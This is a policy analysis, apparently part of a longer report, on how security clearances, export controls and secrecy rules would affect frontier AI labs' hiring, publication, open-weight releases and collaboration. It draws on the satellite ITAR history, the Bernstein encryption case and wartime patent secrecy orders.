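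Clearance-like rules are a poor way to apply that compulsion, though. The president's classification order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a lab's own weights. Congress could extend classification to privately produced information, as it did in 1946 for nuclear weapon designs. But if every researcher then needed a clearance, every non-citizen would have to leave the work. In the illustrative lab of 1,000 researchers, that would exclude the 300 foreign persons and the green-card holders.

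The objection from *Egan* is more serious still. If the whole lab depended on clearances, officials could remove any of its researchers, or close its main business, for reasons that courts would hardly examine. The Anthropic dispute makes this a practical concern. Judge Lin was able to find retaliation partly because she had the government's emails and memos, and a lab challenging clearance decisions might never get a court to review such evidence.

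RAND studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health-care companies, and warned that overly strict rules could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm the country's competitiveness. That warning applies less to a few rich labs than to the start-ups trying to join them. Applying the rules only above a threshold of model capability would exempt most small companies.

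The comparison with nuclear facilities supports a milder approach than clearances. Operators of American nuclear power plants vet their own staff under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules. They check criminal records, assess people psychologically and watch for worrying behaviour, but they can hire non-citizens, and anyone they turn away can ask for a review.

A similar law for AI labs could require strong protection for the weights and let a technical agency test that protection by trying to break in. The law would need published criteria and a right of appeal to a court, so that officials could not fail a lab for refusing a contract. Labs would still have to spend money and lose some freedom over how they work, but they would give up much less control over whom they employ and what they build.

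## Judging what happens to publication, open weights and outside collaboration

A lab that takes on classified work also loses some freedom to choose what it publishes and whom it works with. The loss is probably smaller than it looks, because frontier labs have already stopped publishing much of what the rules would restrict.

### How the rules reach a researcher's paper

The non-disclosure agreement that comes with a clearance lasts for life. A researcher who is unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorised official before she discloses it. People with access to sensitive compartmented information also sign an agreement to submit for review anything they plan to publish that draws on that intelligence or describes the work behind it. This prepublication review covers blog posts, talks and even novels, and the agency has up to 30 working days to answer. In *Snepp v. United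 States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not argue in the case that the book contained secrets.

A cleared engineer's paper on a faster training method needs no review if it doesn't draw on her classified work. But it is hard to be sure of that, because someone who has spent a year watching a model misread intelligence reports may not be able to say where her next idea came from.

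The number of papers that raise this question depends on how many people the lab clears. In the earlier illustrative lab, 150 of the 1,600 engineers and researchers are cleared. If each paper had ten authors drawn at random from the 1,600, about 63% of papers would have at least one cleared author. With only 20 cleared people, it would be about 12%. Real teams are not chosen at random, and most of these papers would need no review, but somebody would have to check each one to find out.

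A common clause in Defense Department contracts bars the whole company from releasing even unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval, which the company must request at least ten business days before release. The clause exempts information that is already public and research that the contracting officer has agreed in writing is fundamental. The flexible agreements that the Pentagon uses for prototypes need not contain this clause, so a lab may be able to negotiate a better one. It should ask for a clause that names the approving official, sets a deadline for decisions and states which research is exempt.

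These restrictions do not automatically extend to a lab's commercial research. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a category of sensitive but unclassified material called controlled unclassified information. The category excludes information that a company keeps on its own systems, unless an agency supplied it or the company created it on an agency's behalf. It is harder to determine whether the restrictions cover an improvement that a lab develops partly with Pentagon money.

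An approval clause can also bring research under export controls, because research loses the EAR's fundamental-research exemption while an official can still block its publication. Until the official approves it, the lab may need a licence to show a foreign colleague any draft that contains controlled technology. This is mainly a concern for work on chips.

Universities have more to lose, because many rely on the exemption to keep their laboratories open to students of every nationality. A professor may sensibly turn down a joint project if the lab's contract gives the Pentagon a say over the results.

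### When publishing is easier than sharing

Export law can make it simpler to give something to everyone than to a few trusted people. A lab that writes software containing technology on the Commerce list may need a separate licence for each country to send it privately to research groups in Britain, Japan and India. If the lab posts the software on a public website instead, the EAR generally no longer apply, even though a Chinese military laboratory can then download it too.

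The loophole mainly concerns technology under the EAR. Nobody may publish classified information, and the State Department's position is that a company needs approval before it releases ITAR technical data to the public.

Government policy on whole models has followed the same pattern. The withdrawn control on model weights exempted published ones, and the June letter to Anthropic applied to two closed models. At a meeting on 4 August 2026, the administration told AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency, adds that the voluntary tests were for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models might face review later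 if their abilities improved sharply. Nine days after the meeting, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models in the tests. It is unclear whether it did.

Exempting open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can fix or withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall downloaded weights. The exemption may have had other purposes, such as helping American open models compete with Chinese ones.

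The incentive is unlikely to change what happens to a lab's best model. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to their models, and neither would give away its main product to avoid a licence application. Nvidia sells chips, so free models help its business, and it loses nothing by releasing them under an exemption. The incentive probably has most effect on things a frontier lab has no strong reason to publish or withhold, such as older models, datasets and testing tools.

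### How open the labs already were

The best measure of what labs disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study by researchers at Stanford and other universities that scores companies on 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. xAI tied for the lowest score, with 14.

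The averages are not strictly comparable. The 2025 edition changed many of the indicators and added companies that scored badly. Six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, did not submit their own reports, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. Companies that submit reports tend to score higher. But some of the decline was real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the top scorers, disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 was significantly delayed (Stanford, 2025).

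If security rules had caused the decline, the companies with the most classified work should have become more secretive than the rest, but judging by the scores, the opposite happened.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Connection to classified or military work |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Runs Secret and Top Secret clouds |
| Anthropic | −5 | Top Secret facility clearance on the public record |
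| Google | −6 | Pentagon prototype award in 2025 |
| OpenAI | −14 | Pentagon prototype award in 2025 |
| Meta | −29 | Not among the four labs with those awards |
| Mistral | −37 | French company, outside the American clearance system |

Six companies are too few to prove much, and Mistral's fall may be partly due to the missing report. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that clearances made the labs secretive. Competition is a better explanation, and lawsuits over training data probably contributed. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones.

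OpenAI released a family of open-weight models on 5 August 2025, as announced in Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). But the labs keep their best models closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the four highest-ranked models on one widely used index were closed at the start of September 2026, and the next four were open or due to be. It also examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data, so releasing weights does not guarantee that the research is open.

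Chinese companies now lead in large open models. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's data, says that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July were adaptations of Chinese ones. In five of those seven months, the largest original American release was below 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese release was never below 754 billion. The exceptions came from Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up. The report also describes American open releases shifting from Meta and Google towards the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD.

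No American rule forced any of this. Mozilla says Washington debated banning open weights in the summer and decided against it. Even Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

The rules would therefore add fairly specific restrictions. A cleared lab would publish less about faults it found in military use and would have to wait for some approvals. Its outside partners might lose access to unreleased models at short notice, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in June. A general licence requirement for models would damage collaboration far more than the clearance rules would, because a lab could not share a closed model with a foreign university without asking the government.

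### Commercial satellites under the ITAR

The experience of American satellite makers is the best-known warning about strict export controls. Commercial satellites moved from the ITAR to the Commerce Department's control list in 1996. Congress returned them to the ITAR, effective 1999, after two American companies allegedly helped a Chinese rocket maker investigate failed launches. Most commercial satellites left the ITAR again in November 2014.

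American companies lost a lot of business soon after the 1999 change, although estimates differ. Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reports figures from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* describes a seven-month study that attributed the losses mainly to the controls. Hoffner disputes that explanation in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020), which CSIS published.

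| Source | US share before the change | US share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS figures in Satellite Today | 83% on average | 50% |
| Los Angeles Times | About 75% on average | 45% in 2000 |
| Hoffner | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05, then 69% in 2013 |

The starting points vary partly because the sources measure different things. For example, the Los Angeles Times average counts satellites in orbit, while Hoffner uses manufacturing revenue.

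The case against the ITAR is that it drove foreign satellite buyers to other suppliers. Buyers did not want to wait for American licences, and the French company Alcatel advertised satellites free of ITAR parts. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to CSIS. An article in The Space Review noted that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to American export rules since the change, but acknowledged that the rules were not the only cause of the decline. In a government survey, American space companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

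Hoffner's main objection is that the American share had recovered to 69% by 2013, when satellites were still under the ITAR. The industry books revenue when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the order, so many of the satellites counted in 1996–98 were ordered while the ITAR still applied. The dot-com crash also hurt American satellite companies just after the change. The best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite contained American parts whose makers had neglected to get export licences.

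The recovery is good evidence that the ITAR did not permanently ruin the industry, though the American share might have been higher without the rules. If the study counted satellites at launch, the sudden drop in 2000 is hard to blame on a rule from 1999, because of the delay between order and launch. The lost-sales figure is probably too high, because it comes from companies that wanted looser rules.

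A later survey, covering 2009 to 2012, gives a better idea of how companies respond. About 26% of respondents had avoided exporting ITAR-controlled space products, and 10% had changed their research spending. Only 2% had moved production or research abroad. An AI lab would probably also give up some foreign customers before it left the country.

Foreign customers can replace an American AI model more easily than an American satellite. They can download a Chinese model and switch within days, whereas satellite buyers had to find another manufacturer and wait years. However, ordinary commercial models are not on the Munitions List, so the satellite industry's experience would apply to them only if the government controlled them in some other way.

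### Encryption and the Bernstein case

The government also used to treat encryption software as a munition. In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and some papers explaining it. He later sued over the requirement to get a licence before publishing. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and then that the ITAR licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that it required people to get official permission before speaking.

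Just before the second of those rulings, President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, according to the later decision posted by EFF (1997). Bernstein amended his complaint and won again. In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression protected by the First Amendment.

The court withdrew that opinion later in 1999, according to Fandom's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, though people often cite it as if it settled the matter. In 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the encryption rules were legal. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let people post encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government. The department dropped the notice requirement for most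 such code in 2021.

The litigation probably encouraged this change, but so did commercial pressure. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and foreign companies could supply it.

Bernstein's argument would help an AI researcher who wants to publish a paper or training code, because other researchers read both to learn how something works. It is much weaker for model weights, because the Ninth Circuit relied on cryptographers' use of source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of numbers for that purpose. A lab could argue that published weights still convey something to researchers who study them, but no court has accepted this.

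The practical lesson from encryption applies only partly to AI. Controls lose much of their value once foreign suppliers offer something similar, as Chinese labs increasingly do. But while one student could write the encryption program Snuffle, training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power. The government can therefore watch a few large companies much more easily than it could watch every cryptographer.

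### Wartime secrecy orders on patents

The most careful evidence about secrecy and innovation comes from the Second World War. From 1940 to 1945, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret, about one in 25 applications. They could not publish or sell their inventions freely and had no right of appeal. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of November 1945.

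Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that had received secrecy orders. Firms with a larger share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small firms and those without wartime government research contracts.

Gross then looked at how secrecy affected later inventions. Secret patents tended to be more important than others, so comparing them with public ones would be misleading. He instead used the fact that most of the secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention from 1940 had typically lost about two and a half years to secrecy, while one from 1945 had lost almost nothing. For firms without government contracts, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than one filed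 in 1940, after allowing for differences between fields and years. The gap came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work but did not permanently suppress the ideas.

There was no detectable effect on citations for firms with government research contracts. This may be partly because they could ask for permission to share secret inventions with other trusted firms.

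Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of those from secret patents did. This evidence comes from one company, so it is only an illustration.

However, the policy did what the government wanted. Terms from secret patents did not become much more common in books and other patents until 1945, when the orders were ending.

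Patent data miss any inventing that a firm carried on in private after it stopped patenting, although Gross thinks this is less likely because small firms reacted most. Citations also show only that two inventions are related, so they can't establish that one inventor learned from the other.

The difference between contractors and other firms is probably the most useful finding for AI. Cleared labs would resemble the contractors, since they could still share secret work with the government and with each other. The harm would fall on outside researchers, such as academics and small companies that build on published methods. A delay of two and a half years would also matter much more in AI than it did in chemistry.

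The comparison with wartime secrecy orders exaggerates the harm to the labs themselves. Those orders usually stopped inventors from selling their inventions, but a lab can keep its methods secret and still sell access to the model. Labs already do this by choice, so compulsory secrecy would change less for them than it did for a small manufacturer in 1942.

### The case for secrecy and how to test it

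Supporters of more secrecy point out that whoever copies a model's weights can train away its safeguards and use it unmonitored. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers, by contrast, can ban a dangerous user. Published methods carry some of the same risk, because they help a rival build a comparable model. Gross's findings suggest that secrecy can hold for several years when the government enforces it.

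Keeping weights secret does not stop distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) says that Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts at this in October 2026. Anthropic responded with technical measures, such as preventing users from altering the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Restricting researchers' papers would not have helped prevent distillation.

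Secrecy may also protect a lead for less time than its supporters hope. Hugging Face's autumn report found that leading open models reached similar benchmark scores two to five months after the best closed ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Benchmarks can understate the gap, and Mozilla found a larger one in professional work and in handling very long documents. A few months can still be valuable if software companies use them to fix vulnerabilities before attackers get a similar model.

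The effect of more secrecy depends on why the gap is so short. If Chinese labs keep up by reading American papers and copying American models, more secrecy should make them fall further behind. If they rely mostly on their own research, it would achieve little and mostly hurt American researchers. American labs became more secretive between 2024 and 2025, yet open models did not fall far behind, which suggests that Chinese labs rely mostly on their own research. This evidence is weak because computing power and copying through ordinary user accounts also affect the gap.

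If the gap grew from four months to a year after labs stopped publishing a type of research, and American progress in that area did not slow, that would be good evidence that secrecy was worth it. The government could also give two groups of testers the same hacking task. Both would have the best open model, but only one would have the withheld model or method. If the two groups did equally well, there would be no security reason to keep withholding the model or method.

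The harm from restrictions is harder to measure, because nobody can count the papers that researchers never wrote. Labs could copy Gross's approach by releasing similar methods after different delays, perhaps three months for some and a year for others, and comparing how much outside work followed. They could also record how many serious faults outsiders find in open and closed models, and how long each takes to fix. No public study appears to have measured both the benefits and the harms of restrictions for AI.

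For now, the case for secrecy is strongest for the weights of the most capable models and for detailed results of tests on weapons and hacking. A leak of either could not be undone, and most outside researchers can do useful work without them. The case is much weaker for safety methods and general research on training, where outsiders are more likely to find mistakes and foreign labs may soon reach the same results on their own.
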